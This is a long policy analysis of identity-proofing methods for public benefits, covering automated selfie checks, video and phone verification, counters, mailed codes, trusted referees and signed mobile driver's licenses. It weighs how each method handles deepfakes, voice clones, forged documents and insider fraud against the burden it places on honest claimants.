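The department also disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic, about one in four, for failing to respond to its requests. In almost all of these cases the worker had not sent extra identity documents in time, or EDD had not processed them. Each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail at one point, and fewer than 1% of callers reached a staff member. About 200,000 workers appealed and 78% won, which reversed about 156,000 refusals. That rate can't be applied to workers who didn't appeal, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

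### Waiting for a second chance

Claimants whom ID.me's software could not verify had to wait for a video call with an employee. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reports that the company sent 10% to 15% of users to these calls. That is close to the 15% in the worked example, although some of the users sent to calls were impostors whom the software had rightly stopped.

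In April 2021 the average wait was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me checked unemployment claims, and nearly 10 hours in North Dakota. The company had stopped offering appointments because it thought they were "hindering efficiency". Someone sharing a phone or using a library computer could hardly stay in a queue that long.

The chairs who released the report were strongly critical of ID.me, but the waiting times came from the company's own data. New Jersey's average wait was six minutes, which the chairs credit to the state's having also hired another company that checked people in person. One state can't prove that in-person checks shortened the wait, since New Jersey may have had fewer people in the queue.

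### The people whose identities thieves use

Strict identity checks can protect honest people as well as the state's money, because when an impostor passes, the state may block the real person's own claim. In July 2026 GAO told Congress that victims of identity theft can lose time and suffer distress, and that people whose Social Security numbers are used in synthetic identities may have difficulty getting benefits. Thieves have also used stolen details to redirect Social Security payments to themselves.

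Loosening the checks therefore replaces some refusals with others that are harder to see. An honest applicant who fails a selfie check knows at once and can seek help, but a victim of identity theft may not find out until months later, after the money is gone.

A California State Assembly summary of state audit findings attributes $1 billion in potentially fraudulent payments to EDD's removal of a safeguard against paying people with unconfirmed identities. Of the 24 agencies that used face recognition contractors, 22 told the Department of Labor OIG that the contractors had reduced improper payments, though the agencies were judging a service they had chosen.

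Strict checks protect victims only to the extent that they stop impostors. In the worked example, up to 50,000 people could have a claim filed in their name if no one checked identities. If the two checks fail independently, they reduce that number to 350, which is a strong argument for accepting many refusals that can later be corrected. But if forgeries defeat both checks half the time, 25,000 people remain exposed.

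There is some evidence of the second case. GAO's testimony describes a May 2025 contract document in which GSA said that fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's IAL2 process. GSA's anti-fraud team expected such attempts to become far more sophisticated and wanted an additional layer of verification.

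## Checks by a person: video call, telephone, counter and post

If automated checks refuse many honest applicants and may also accept forgeries, agencies can have a person decide instead. How much this helps depends on what that person can see, hear or handle. An agent on a video call sees the same kind of images that the software judges, a telephone agent hears only a voice, and a clerk at a counter can hold the ID card. Agencies can also mail a code, which leaves no staff member for an impostor to deceive but requires the applicant to receive mail at a particular address.

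| Channel | What a successful check shows | Where it breaks | What a thief needs for each extra identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video call | Someone who looks like the license photo appears to respond live | Fabricated video, which people recognize unreliably | Another live call |
| Telephone | The caller knows certain details or can sign in to an account | Stolen details or a hijacked account | Another phone call |
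| Counter | A living person with a physical card is in the room | A good forged card, a lookalike or a corrupt clerk | Another card and another visit |
| Post | Someone can open mail at the address on record | Relatives, housemates and mail-forwarding fraud | Access to another mailbox |

### Video calls

On a video call, the agent inspects the applicant's license and compares its portrait with the face on the screen. Temoshok and colleagues require the applicant to stay in view throughout and the provider to supply good image feeds and monitors. The agent must be able to flag a suspicious session, and the provider must use the same defenses against injected video as in an automated check.

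Experiments suggest that agents cannot reliably recognize a deepfake by looking at it. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 40 videos, half of them fake, and learned after each judgment whether the video was real. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they judged the same videos again in a new order, they were right only 68% of the time. With a second collection of videos, accuracy rose from 60% to 68%.

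The second round was an easy test because the participants had already been told every answer. Even so, they changed their minds on about three in ten videos, sometimes from right to wrong. They caught more fakes but wrongly doubted real videos as often as before. They also rated their confidence about 12 percentage points above their accuracy.

An overconfident agent is unlikely to ask for a second opinion. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants did better, recognizing 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos, but were equally confident about both. At those rates, agents judging 900 honest claimants and 100 impostors using deepfakes would let 28 impostors through and suspect 189 honest people.

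Still photographs are harder to check. Some providers have staff review a selfie after the applicant has left, which NIST permits. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake face photographs and concludes that untrained people often perform near chance at detecting high-quality ones.

These volunteers watched recordings, whereas an agent on a call can act on a suspicion. NIST requires providers to include random requests in video sessions, such as asking the applicant to move, and to train agents to notice signs of manipulation, such as delays or inconsistent skin tone. The requests expose a video prepared in advance. A live face swap can follow them because it copies the movements of the person behind it, but each movement may produce a visible error.

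*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) found that random requests made face swaps easier to detect in 108 live sessions. The complete system accepted about 3% of the attacks and refused 11% of genuine sessions. Only six volunteers took part, and software rather than a human agent judged the calls. The result supports NIST's rule in principle, but it does not show how well a tired employee would detect face swaps.

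Agents can look for signs of coercion and social engineering, which face-matching software doesn't attempt. NIST requires training in recognizing these signs, so an agent might notice that a frightened applicant is repeating instructions from someone off screen. Every check of the images would pass in that case, because the face and the license are both genuine.

### Germany's ban on video identification

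In 2022, Gematik, the body responsible for Germany's digital health network, prohibited health insurers from identifying their members by video. According to Externer Datenschutzbeauftragter Dresden, a data protection consultancy, Gematik acted on findings by the Chaos Computer Club, an association of security researchers who had defeated the video procedures. The researchers also rejected the idea that adding AI had fixed the procedures' known weaknesses.

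Bitkom, the German technology industry association, objected that Gematik had banned every service without warning instead of approaching the providers suspected of having security gaps. Health insurance members who wanted digital health services that required identification now had to visit a branch of their insurer or a post office.

Bitkom represents companies that lose business from such a ban, but the drawback it complains of is real. However, the providers shared a basic weakness, because each had to trust pictures from a device it didn't control. Gematik also had to weigh the sensitivity of health records against the time individual investigations would take.

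Part of the market returned quickly. In *Volle Flexibilität* (2022), a press release from that December, the identification company Nect announced that insurers could use its fully automated video method to register members for their online branches. Nect also offered methods that read the chip in an identity card or passport. This is the vendor's own account, and online branches are a narrower use than the health network to which the ban applied. Germany's fallback was staffed counters, and a state can rely on them for benefits in an emergency only if it has kept enough of them open.

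### Recognizing a voice

A telephone agent cannot see a caller's face or documents. The best controlled evidence on whether the agent can rely on the caller's voice instead comes from Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers and ran two experiments with 604 listeners in total.

In the first experiment, listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some clips were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not simply agreeing to everything.

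In the second experiment, listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. They judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. Most of the clips lasted only a few seconds, so listeners may do better in a real conversation.

The second result is more relevant to a benefit agency because its staff have normally never heard the claimant before. A thief calling about Teresa Baca's claim only needs to sound like a plausible adult woman. Voice cloning matters more where an agency compares callers with a stored voice sample. Elsewhere, artificial voices mainly help a criminal make more calls and sound like people of any age or sex.

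Agents asked to listen for artificial voices would also suspect some real callers. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players recognized 71% of fake voices, nearly the same as in a similar 2021 study, but accepted only 64% of real voices as real, down from 73%. Social Security's national number was handling nearly 1.3 million calls a week in 2025, according to Biometric Update. If its agents doubted real callers as often as the players did, they would suspect more than 450,000 people a week.

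Actual agents would probably be less suspicious than the players, because the players knew they were looking for fakes and half the clips were fake. By contrast, listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* leaned toward calling cloned voices human, so the caller's voice is weak evidence either way.

Training has not helped much so far. In Müller and Choong's listening game, players' accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15, then stopped improving after about 20. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not make them better at identifying it. Software scored about 95% in Müller and Choong's game, although they warn that such detectors can fail on voices from unfamiliar systems.

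### Social Security's telephone checks

A voice is weak proof of identity, so agencies usually identify callers by asking about personal details. This method had weaknesses long before voice cloning. In March 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US retirement and disability benefits, tried to stop relying on these questions. People would have had to use an online account or visit an office to claim benefits or change the bank account for their payments.

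The agency's main argument was that about 40% of direct-deposit fraud involved someone calling to change bank details, according to CBS News' *Social Security Administration to curtail some toll-free phone services*. That figure doesn't show what share of these calls were fraudulent. The share could be very small, because Nextgov/FCW reported that direct-deposit fraud amounted to a fraction of a percent of the money SSA pays each year.

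The evidence for restricting new phone claims was much weaker, with two probable frauds among more than 110,000 claims. Former Social Security Administration commissioner Michael Astrue told AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, that the phone service had been "essentially fraud-free".

SSA retreated in stages:

- **March 2025.** It exempted claims for disability insurance, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, a program for people with low incomes, where the applicant could not use an online account. The change appears in SSA's *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025).
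- **April 2025.** It allowed people to make every type of claim by phone, as SSA's *Social Security Administration Implements New Anti-Fraud Measures to Enhance Telephone Claim Processing* (2025) explains. Software would look for anomalies in the claimant's account, and only flagged callers would have to prove their identity in person. SSA expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year, or 1.6%, based on figures reported by AARP.
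- **May 2025.** It dropped the three-day hold on phone claims.
- **July 2025.** It planned to require a one-time code for routine requests such as a tax form, then made the code optional. Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025) reports that SSA's own filing had expected the plan to send 3.4 million more people to field offices.

The rules changed so often that SSA's staff and its regulatory filings seemed inconsistent with each other, according to Biometric Update's *Social Security Admin eases phone ID verification rules, but confusion persists*.

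The present rule, described in SSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), applies the stricter check only to changes to bank details. During the call, the caller signs in to an online Social Security account and generates an eight-digit code, valid for three hours. The caller reads the code to the agent, who enters it to confirm the caller's identity. For claims, the code is optional, and callers can still answer questions about themselves instead, according to AARP.

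The distinction makes sense given the fraud that SSA found. A thief who changes the bank account on an existing benefit receives the money directly. A new claim usually gives staff more to check, and SSA found almost no fraud there. But the agency says that criminals have become better at obtaining the answers to its questions, so it needs to keep measuring fraud in claims rather than assume it will stay low.

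A caller who gives the code shows that they control an online account, which people open through Login.gov or ID.me, so the phone check is only as reliable as those services' online checks. A con artist might also persuade the account's real owner to read out a code.

SSA estimates that 528,626 callers a year will change their bank details with a code and another 26,343 will try and fail. It expects the other 2,084,532, or 79% of the total, to drop out and use another method, such as going through their bank or visiting an office. Kimery (2026), in *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale*, reports that 105 million people now have online accounts, but evidently many callers do not have one or cannot use it during a call.

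SSA reported that its new bank-change checks flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers between March 29 and April 26, 2025, and estimated that they saved $19.9 million. Up to 72% of people with flagged requests did not try again, which SSA called a strong sign that many of the requests were not legitimate. But some of those people may simply have given up, as some of California's unverified claimants did.

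### The counter

Checking applicants in person at a counter removes the main weakness of the remote channels, which is that the applicant supplies the camera. A trained agent can also examine security features that a photograph of the document does not show. NIST requires providers to supply tools suited to the type of document, such as magnifiers and ultraviolet lights, and to train staff with comparisons of relatives, twins and people who look alike.

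Fraud at a counter is also slow. A thief who proved four false identities a day would need 250 working days to prove 1,000, with a convincing physical card for each. The thief would also risk leaving a witness and perhaps a security recording. Fraud rings could hire people to make the visits, but every recruit costs money and might talk to the police.

This protection depends on careful inspection of the card, because a forged card can carry the visitor's own portrait. The agency should find out what training and equipment the clerk has, and whether the system also compares the card's details with the issuer's records.

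Under the Labor Department's arrangement for unemployment claims, in-person identity checks often take place at a post office. More than 18,000 post offices offered Login.gov's in-person check in 2024, far more locations than a state labor department could run itself. A state that comes to depend on these sites will need a plan for when the federal money ends.

Because claimants must complete Login.gov's online steps first, someone who has no internet access or whose details are wrong in a database may never reach the clerk. A pass rate that counts only people who arrived would miss them, so a state should also ask how many claimants started the process, how many received a barcode and how many used it.

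Travel is the largest burden for many claimants. Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026) cites SSA's figure that 15,000 Alaskans need a replacement Social Security card each year and often travel long distances at high cost to get one. SSA has sent mobile teams to remote areas and is moving the requests online. Limited mobility can also make the trip difficult. AARP describes a woman of nearly 80 who uses a walker, no longer drives, and would need someone to take her to the office and help her in and out of the car.

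The Alaska case shows agencies moving people away from the counter for good reasons, even as deepfakes make checks there more valuable. A mobile team can reduce this conflict by bringing the agency's own camera and inspector to places where claimants already are.

### A code by post

Mailing a code is slower than the other methods and involves almost no technology. The letter goes to an address confirmed in official records, and the applicant enters the code to finish the identity check.

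A thief who has bought Baca's details may know her address but still has to get the letter. To do this for 1,000 victims, the thief needs access to 1,000 mailboxes in different places, and better AI does not reduce that work. The thief cannot enter a more convenient address, because it would not match the official record. Temoshok and colleagues conclude that mailed codes are a reasonable deterrent to high-volume attacks and considerably lengthen the time before an attack pays off.

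The wait for the letter gives an agency time to notice patterns, such as hundreds of claims from one device. The letter may also warn the victim. If Baca has not lost her job but receives a code for an unemployment claim, she has a reason to call the state, provided that the letter explains what to do. NIST recommends sending the final notice of a successful IAL2 proofing to a postal address for the same reason.

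Mailed codes are most vulnerable to people close to the applicant. A relative or housemate can open the letter and may know Baca's birth date and Social Security number. A thief can also defeat the check by having the victim's mail forwarded. NIST advises organizations that consider such attacks likely and harmful to offer other methods or add controls. Because both kinds of fraud usually affect a few victims at a time, mailed codes still protect a program's budget better than they protect someone living with an abusive partner.

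The delay also affects honest claimants. If a letter takes a week, a worker with California's average benefit waits longer for $330. People who have recently moved may never receive the letter, and those without a stable address can't use this route. A state could reduce the delay by mailing the code as soon as the worker files, so the wait overlaps with its normal review of the claim.

### Referees and references

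Some applicants cannot pass an identity check by any standard route. Suppose a fire destroys Baca's home and license, leaving her nowhere to receive mail. NIST's guidelines provide two ways for people to help her.

A trusted referee is a trained person who can judge unusual cases. The referee may work for the provider, the agency or a third party. NIST recommends referees for applicants who lack the required documents, such as homeless people, disaster victims, people with disabilities and victims of identity theft. The referee might accept an expired license along with other papers that match it, or review a marriage certificate that explains why Baca's surname does not match a record. Referees can work in person or by video, but on video they have the same difficulty with deepfakes as any other agent.

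An applicant reference is someone who vouches for the applicant, such as a caseworker at a shelter. The reference can confirm Baca's identity, a detail such as her address, or her circumstances, but cannot approve her. The provider must first prove the reference's identity to at least the level Baca needs. It must also record who vouched for whom and explain the legal consequences of vouching.

A reference gives the agency evidence that does not depend on Baca's documents or camera, and a named person who has something to lose by lying. But a fraud ring could supply its own references. An agency can make this harder by asking for proof of the relationship, which NIST allows where a risk assessment calls for it. It can also check whether anyone vouches for an unusual number of applicants. A caseworker may have an innocent reason for doing so, so a high number should lead to a phone call to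 the shelter, not an automatic refusal.

Exceptions attract fraudsters because they relax the rules. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require the provider to write down in advance which failures qualify for a referee. For each session, the provider must record why the referee was needed, the evidence presented and the referee's decision. The applicant still has to persuade the referee, a person who can ask for more evidence, whereas loosening the software's threshold would help every impostor who nearly passed.

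### Staff numbers and corrupt insiders

If each attended check takes 15 minutes and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, a state that gave attended checks to all 1,000,000 applicants in the earlier example would need about 139 employees for this task alone. It would need about 27 if it checked only the 195,500 applicants whom the automated checks refused.

An emergency would overwhelm either team. Checking the million new claims that California received in one week of March 2020 would have taken 6,250 people working 40 hours each. An agency can't train that many inspectors in a few days. In 2021, ID.me's video calls had long queues because there were too few agents to meet demand.

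Agencies may lack the staff for these checks even in an ordinary year. The 3.4 million extra visits in SSA's July 2025 filing would have required about 470 more employees at the same pace, if the figure covers one year. AARP reported that SSA was then cutting its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000 and that nearly 2,000 employees had left its field offices.

Employees can also be bribed, and an insider doesn't need to forge anything. In 2020 a contract claims examiner at Michigan's unemployment agency took bribes to lift the fraud holds on false claims, and was later sentenced to almost five years in prison. Earlier identity checks offer little protection if someone with the right password can override them.

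Agencies can limit what one dishonest employee can do. For example, under SSA's rule for changes to bank details, if a caller in dire need can neither generate a code nor visit an office, an agent interviews the caller and fills in a form, and a manager decides whether to allow the change by phone. Requiring two people makes bribery harder, but not if managers approve every form without reading it.

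A state could also assign applicants to agents at random, so that a criminal could not direct accomplices to a bribed agent. It could compare how often each agent approves applicants whom the software refused, and have someone else repeat a sample of the checks. NIST requires records of referee sessions to include the referee's name and decision, which would make such reviews possible.

### The student-aid rule

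The US Department of Education tried returning to attended checks on a large scale in 2025. It was concerned about "ghost students", false applicants who enroll in colleges, often under stolen identities, to collect financial aid. Online courses make this easier because the college may never meet the student.

In June 2025 the department announced that colleges would have to check the identity of some first-time aid applicants, about 125,000 people in the summer term. Each had to show a college official a valid government photo ID, in person or on a live video call. The department described this as a temporary measure while it prepared a permanent screening process for the fall.

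At 15 minutes each, 125,000 checks would take about 31,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 full-time employees, spread over many colleges. This workload was manageable on paper because the department required only a selected group of applicants to attend. The checks' success as a fraud control therefore depended partly on whether the department selected the right people, since a ghost student outside the group would not have been checked.

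Allowing video was reasonable for students who live far from a campus, but it gave up the counter's main advantage, because the official saw the ID and face through the student's own camera. College staff may also lack the training or injection defenses that NIST requires of identity providers. The rule still made fraud more work, because a ring with 500 ghost students would have had to make 500 live appearances instead of submitting 500 forms. If live face swaps become cheap enough to automate, faking video calls will take less work, but a visit to campus will take as long as it does now.

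## Signed digital credentials

A mobile driver's license is a license that a state issues to a digital wallet, an app on a phone, with the state's cryptographic signature on the data. An agency can check that signature over the internet, so claimants can apply from home with evidence that an image generator cannot imitate. Login.gov's help page *About Mobile Driver's Licenses* warns that a photo of a license stored on a phone is not a mobile license, because it has no signature to check.

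### How the check works

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The state's motor vehicle department signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the data since.

When Teresa Baca gets a mobile license, her phone creates its own pair of keys and stores the private one. The state then signs a record containing the phone's public key, an expiry date and a hash of each item on the license, such as her name, birth date and portrait. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from the data, and changing one digit of the birth date produces a completely different hash. The state adds a random value to each item before hashing it, because otherwise someone could hash every possible date to work out a birth date that Baca had chosen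 not to share.

Suppose Baca then uses the license to prove her identity to Login.gov. In simplified form, the exchange has five steps:

1. Login.gov asks the wallet for particular items and sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The wallet shows Baca the request. She unlocks the license and agrees to share the items.
3. The phone sends the items with the state's signed record. It also signs the exchange, including the random number, with its own private key.
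4. Login.gov checks the state's signature, computes the hash of each item and compares the results with the record.
5. Login.gov checks the phone's signature against the public key in the record and confirms that the license is still valid.

The fourth step shows that the data came from the state. The fifth, proof of possession, shows that the phone in the session is the one to which the state issued the license. A thief who copied an earlier exchange could not reuse it, because the phone signed a different random number in that exchange.

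Login.gov also needs the genuine public key of every state whose licenses it accepts. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) distributes these keys through its Digital Trust Service, described in its *mDL Resources*. In August 2026, Oklahoma became the 13th jurisdiction to join, according to AAMVA's *Oklahoma Joins mDL DTS* (2026). For issuing states that have not joined, a provider has to obtain the keys another way.

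Passport chips also hold signed data, including the portrait. A suitable phone can read the chip, and some chips hold a private key to show that they are not copies. But most passports don't require a PIN, so someone with a stolen passport can read its chip too. The provider therefore still has to compare a live face with the signed portrait. The thief can't replace the portrait but could submit a deepfake of the owner.

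### Why a fabricated picture does not help

Software that inspects a photographed license estimates how likely the image is to be genuine, so a better forgery is more likely to pass. The quality of the forgery doesn't matter in a signature check, because a forger cannot produce a valid signature without the state's private key, and a new portrait would not match the hash that the state signed. Selfie deepfakes don't help here either, unless the provider also asks for a selfie.

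This is why the US standard grades mobile licenses as superior evidence, so one can be enough for IAL2 without a selfie. Luigi Ray-Montañez, Login.gov's head of engineering, expected mobile licenses to "simplify and streamline" online identity proofing, according to FedScoop's *Login.gov looks to accept mobile driver's licenses in 'near future'*.

The grade also depends on whether the issuer carried out the attended enrollment that Temoshok and colleagues require. Baca presumably visited a motor vehicle office to get her plastic license, but she may have added the mobile version at home.

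### Enrollment by selfie

Many states let drivers add a mobile license to their phones without returning to the department of motor vehicles (DMV). According to NIST's *From DMV to Wallet*, the applicant typically scans the physical license and takes a selfie, and the state checks both against its records before tying the mobile license to the phone. Virginia's DMV tells drivers to scan their card, complete "a quick face verification" and start using the mobile ID right away.

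If a thief passed that selfie check with a fabricated video of Baca, the state would issue a genuine mobile license in her name to the thief's phone. Every later signature check would succeed, so the thief would need a deepfake only at enrollment and could then use the license at every agency that accepted it.

Enrollment is still harder to defeat than an ordinary remote check in one respect, because the state compares the selfie with the portrait in its own files. A forged card with the thief's portrait would not help the thief. The state can also see when a second phone requests the same license. But the liveness and injection defenses are the same kinds of software that an ordinary provider uses.

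NIST has published a profile of recommended controls for issuing mobile driver's licenses. It largely repeats the IAL2 controls and, like them, sets no limit on how many forgeries the detection tools may miss. The profile is voluntary because NIST cannot direct state motor vehicle departments. Wallet companies may carry out many of the checks on a state's behalf.

NIST's *Building Assurance in the mDL Ecosystem* reports that banks raised the same concern, saying they could see little of how states put licenses on phones and that attackers were "increasingly likely" to focus on this step. The Department of Homeland Security assesses state programs against 79 requirements but does not examine phone enrollment in any detail. *Digital Identities—Mobile Driver's License (mDL)* (Choong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory demonstration built for banks that also excluded enrollment,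 so it provides little evidence about the step that most needs testing.

NIST proposes that states include the enrollment method in the signed data. An agency could then accept a license that a clerk issued at a counter, but ask for a second proof if the holder enrolled by unattended selfie. This would probably require changes to the technical specifications, and standards groups are still working on them. Meanwhile, a cautious bank or agency might demand a selfie every time someone presents a mobile license. NIST wants to avoid that because it would burden users and reduce their privacy. It would also bring back the selfie check, which deepfakes threaten.

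A cheaper safeguard would be for the state to mail a letter to Baca's address on file whenever someone adds her license to a phone, so that she could report an enrollment she hadn't made. NIST's profile for mobile licenses leaves out the notice that ordinary providers must send after identity proofing.

### Who is holding the phone

The signature in the fifth step shows only that Baca's phone took part. The evidence that Baca did too depends on how the wallet is unlocked, which NIST found varies between wallets. NIST proposes that wallets report which of four methods the holder used. For each method, the table adds who else might get past it.

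| How the holder unlocks the license | Who else might be able to unlock it |
|---|---|
| The phone's own PIN, password or pattern | Anyone who knows it, such as a partner or a thief who watched the owner type it |
| The phone's fingerprint or face recognition | Anyone else whose fingerprint or face is stored on the phone |
| A PIN used only for the license | Anyone to whom the holder has given it |
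| A fingerprint or face linked to the license itself | Mainly someone who enrolled as an impostor |

An agency that knew the holder had used only the phone's PIN could ask for another proof, but at present it may not have this information.

If a thief steals the phone, the state can revoke the license remotely. Revocation works only after the owner reports the theft and only if agencies check whether the license has been revoked. States can also issue signed data that expires quickly, so a stolen license stops working unless the phone obtains fresh data.

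Revocation doesn't help a holder who is coerced or tricked into sharing a credential. An abusive partner could force Baca to unlock the license, or a con artist could persuade her that the request came from her bank. The wallet shows her who is asking and what information they want, which might alert her to the con but not protect her from the partner. Like intercepted mail, these frauds threaten individual claimants more than the program's budget.

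Some holders may also cooperate with fraud rings. A person who lends a ring an unlocked phone for a fee would pass all five steps. Comparing bank accounts and devices across claims is more likely to expose the ring.

A thief could also try to add someone else's license to a new phone. Baca has to add her license again when she buys a new phone, and if the state lets her do so by selfie, a thief claiming to be her would face the same selfie check. NIST recommends sending a code to the address in the state's records for people who cannot use face matching, and says the license data should show that the state made an exception. An agency that saw the exception could ask for more evidence.

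### An optional credential

Login.gov began accepting mobile driver's licenses widely on September 22, 2026, but does not require them. *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA presented the change partly as a defense against deepfakes. At launch, the service supported only Google's and Samsung's wallets, which left out people who keep their license in Apple's wallet or a state's own app. According to *New ID type* (2026), a Login.gov newsletter, users with a mobile license don't need to photograph a document or type in their address.

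Signed digital credentials help honest applicants immediately, because they do not have to submit a photo that software could misread if it is blurred. The agency benefits less while it still accepts photos, because an impostor will choose whichever route is easiest to defeat.

GSA's figures imply that about 11% of people who could get a mobile license have one. In the earlier example of a million applications, if 11% of the 950,000 genuine applicants used mobile licenses and all of them passed, the number of genuine applicants refused would fall from about 146,000 to about 130,000. The same number of impostors would pass if they all used photographs.

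To stop more fraud, the agency would have to make the photograph route stricter, for example by adding a mailed code. This would do less harm as more people used mobile licenses, because fewer honest claimants would have to wait for the letter.

The agency still needs a Social Security number to find a worker's wages, and a driver's license doesn't normally include one. Baca would type in hers, and the provider would compare it, along with her name and birth date, with official records. A match would be better evidence than usual because the state had signed the name and birth date she presented. A thief could not present their own mobile license with Baca's number because the names would not match.

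### How many people have one

By March 2026, 20 states and one territory offered mobile licenses, making them available to about 71.5 million people, according to GSA figures that Will reported. GSA counted 8 million users. Login.gov's help page gives the same number of states but an estimate of only 4.5 million holders.

The higher figure seems more plausible. *California quadruples access to mobile driver's licenses* (Biometric Update) reports that more than 3.5 million people had applied in California, and *Georgia mDL, trucker app hit adoption milestones* (McConvey, 2026) puts Georgia's total at 800,000. Those two states alone would account for nearly all of the 4.5 million, although some of California's applicants may not have completed enrollment. Even 8 million is only about 3% of US adults.

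In July 2026, California raised its limit on participation in mobile driver's licenses from 15% of licensed drivers to 60%, or about 16.8 million people. Texas and Minnesota had declined to offer mobile licenses, according to PBS's *What to know as your driver's license gets a digital upgrade*. People who have a mobile license may have few places to use it. LAist's *More than half of California drivers can now use a mobile ID* (2026) notes that California's was valid mainly at airport security and that the police did not accept it.

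Choong and colleagues describe a "chicken-and-egg" problem: people have little reason to get a credential that few services accept, and services have little reason to accept one that few people hold. Federal policy may help. Kimery (2026) reported in *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* that agencies providing the most heavily used public services have one year to deploy Login.gov on the websites the rule covers. That will offer the mobile license option to many more people, though the mandate applies to federal agencies, not state labor departments.

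### Action in Washington

Most other federal action concerns banks. In the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, Congress directed the Treasury to seek public comment on new ways to detect illicit finance, and the Treasury asked about digital identity verification. Choong and colleagues report that the Treasury secretary later promised guidance on how banks could use signed credentials to identify customers. *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) connects the activity at NIST, in Congress and at the Treasury to AI fraud and large breaches of identity data.

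By October, the identity company Socure had added checks of driver's licenses in Google's and Samsung's wallets, following US regulatory guidance (McConvey, 2026, *Socure adds Google, Samsung mDL verification after US regulatory guidance*). Socure combines the signature check with signals about the device and the user's behavior, which is sensible given the doubts about enrollment.

NIST began a project on government services in January 2026, with Login.gov and the Social Security Administration among the participants. *Mobile Driver's License* describes NIST's published design for using mobile driver's licenses with Login.gov. NIST's guides to accepting the licenses online were still drafts in December 2026, with comments due by December 20, according to its *Digital Identities*. Benefit agencies can start now through Login.gov, but the standards may change.

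### Europe's deadline and Britain's wallet

European Union Regulation 2024/1183 requires each member state to offer its residents at least one digital identity wallet by late December 2026. Public bodies that require electronic identification for an online service must accept the wallets, but people are not required to use one.

EU law also regulates enrollment, which US states mostly decide for themselves. A wallet must meet the EU's "high" level of assurance. People can enroll with an existing electronic ID at that level, or with a weaker one plus extra remote checks. The combined checks must reach the same level, but they may depend on a selfie, so the European wallets don't remove the enrollment problem.

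The British government announced the GOV.UK Wallet, a phone app for official documents, in January 2025. Its first document, a digital card for military veterans, launched that October, and the government planned to add a driving licence. The veteran card can show that someone served in the armed forces, which may help with eligibility for some services, but few benefit claimants have one. The wallet will matter more for benefits once most claimants hold a document in it that proves their identity.

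### What the issuer can see

Signed credentials can reveal less than a photograph of a license, because selective disclosure lets the holder share only the requested items. A shop can learn that Baca is over 21 without seeing her address. The privacy benefit is smaller for unemployment insurance, because the agency needs her name, birth date and address, though it doesn't need her height or driving restrictions.

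The greater privacy risk is tracking. If an agency contacted the motor vehicle department each time someone presented a license, the department could build a record of where Baca had used hers, including the day she applied for benefits. Critics call this design "phone home". Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told PBS that states were "sleepwalking" into a version that did not protect privacy. Utah law bans phone-home designs.

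The five-step check avoids this problem because Login.gov can verify the signatures without contacting the state. Checking for revocation could bring the problem back, so NIST recommends methods that don't alert the issuer, such as a list of revoked licenses that agencies download in full. The agency then looks up Baca's license in its own copy.

If a phone reused the same signed record everywhere, agencies could still recognize it by comparing their data, so some systems use rotating identifiers. The wallet's history of what Baca shared can help her spot misuse, but it could also reveal to a controlling partner that she had applied for help.

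### People without a phone or a license

GSA says that 94% of US adults have a driver's license or a passport, according to Government Executive (2025). If the same share applied to the example's 950,000 genuine applicants, 57,000 of them would have neither. Others have a license but no recent phone, or live in a state without mobile licenses.

Login.gov also turns away some people who have identity documents. Its list of *Accepted ID types* excludes foreign passports, military IDs, expired cards and temporary paper licenses. A worker whose license expired last month would need to renew it or use a non-digital route, and lost wages may make the renewal fee hard to pay.

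These claimants will depend on counters, mailed codes and trusted referees for the foreseeable future. An agency that closed those routes to push people toward mobile licenses would cut off many of the poorest and oldest claimants. An agency would have a stronger case for keeping counter staff if they also issued mobile licenses, because they could check applicants' faces in person and enrollment would no longer need a selfie.

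### If the cryptography fails

A signature is only as reliable as its algorithm. Mobile licenses use elliptic-curve signatures. For a common key size, the fastest publicly known attack using an ordinary computer would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far too many to carry out, but researchers may find a faster attack.

On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms now in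 use.

The public therefore does not know whether the weaknesses affect mobile licenses or passports. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard. This does not show that mobile licenses are unaffected, because they use elliptic-curve signatures, which rely on a different mathematical problem from RSA.

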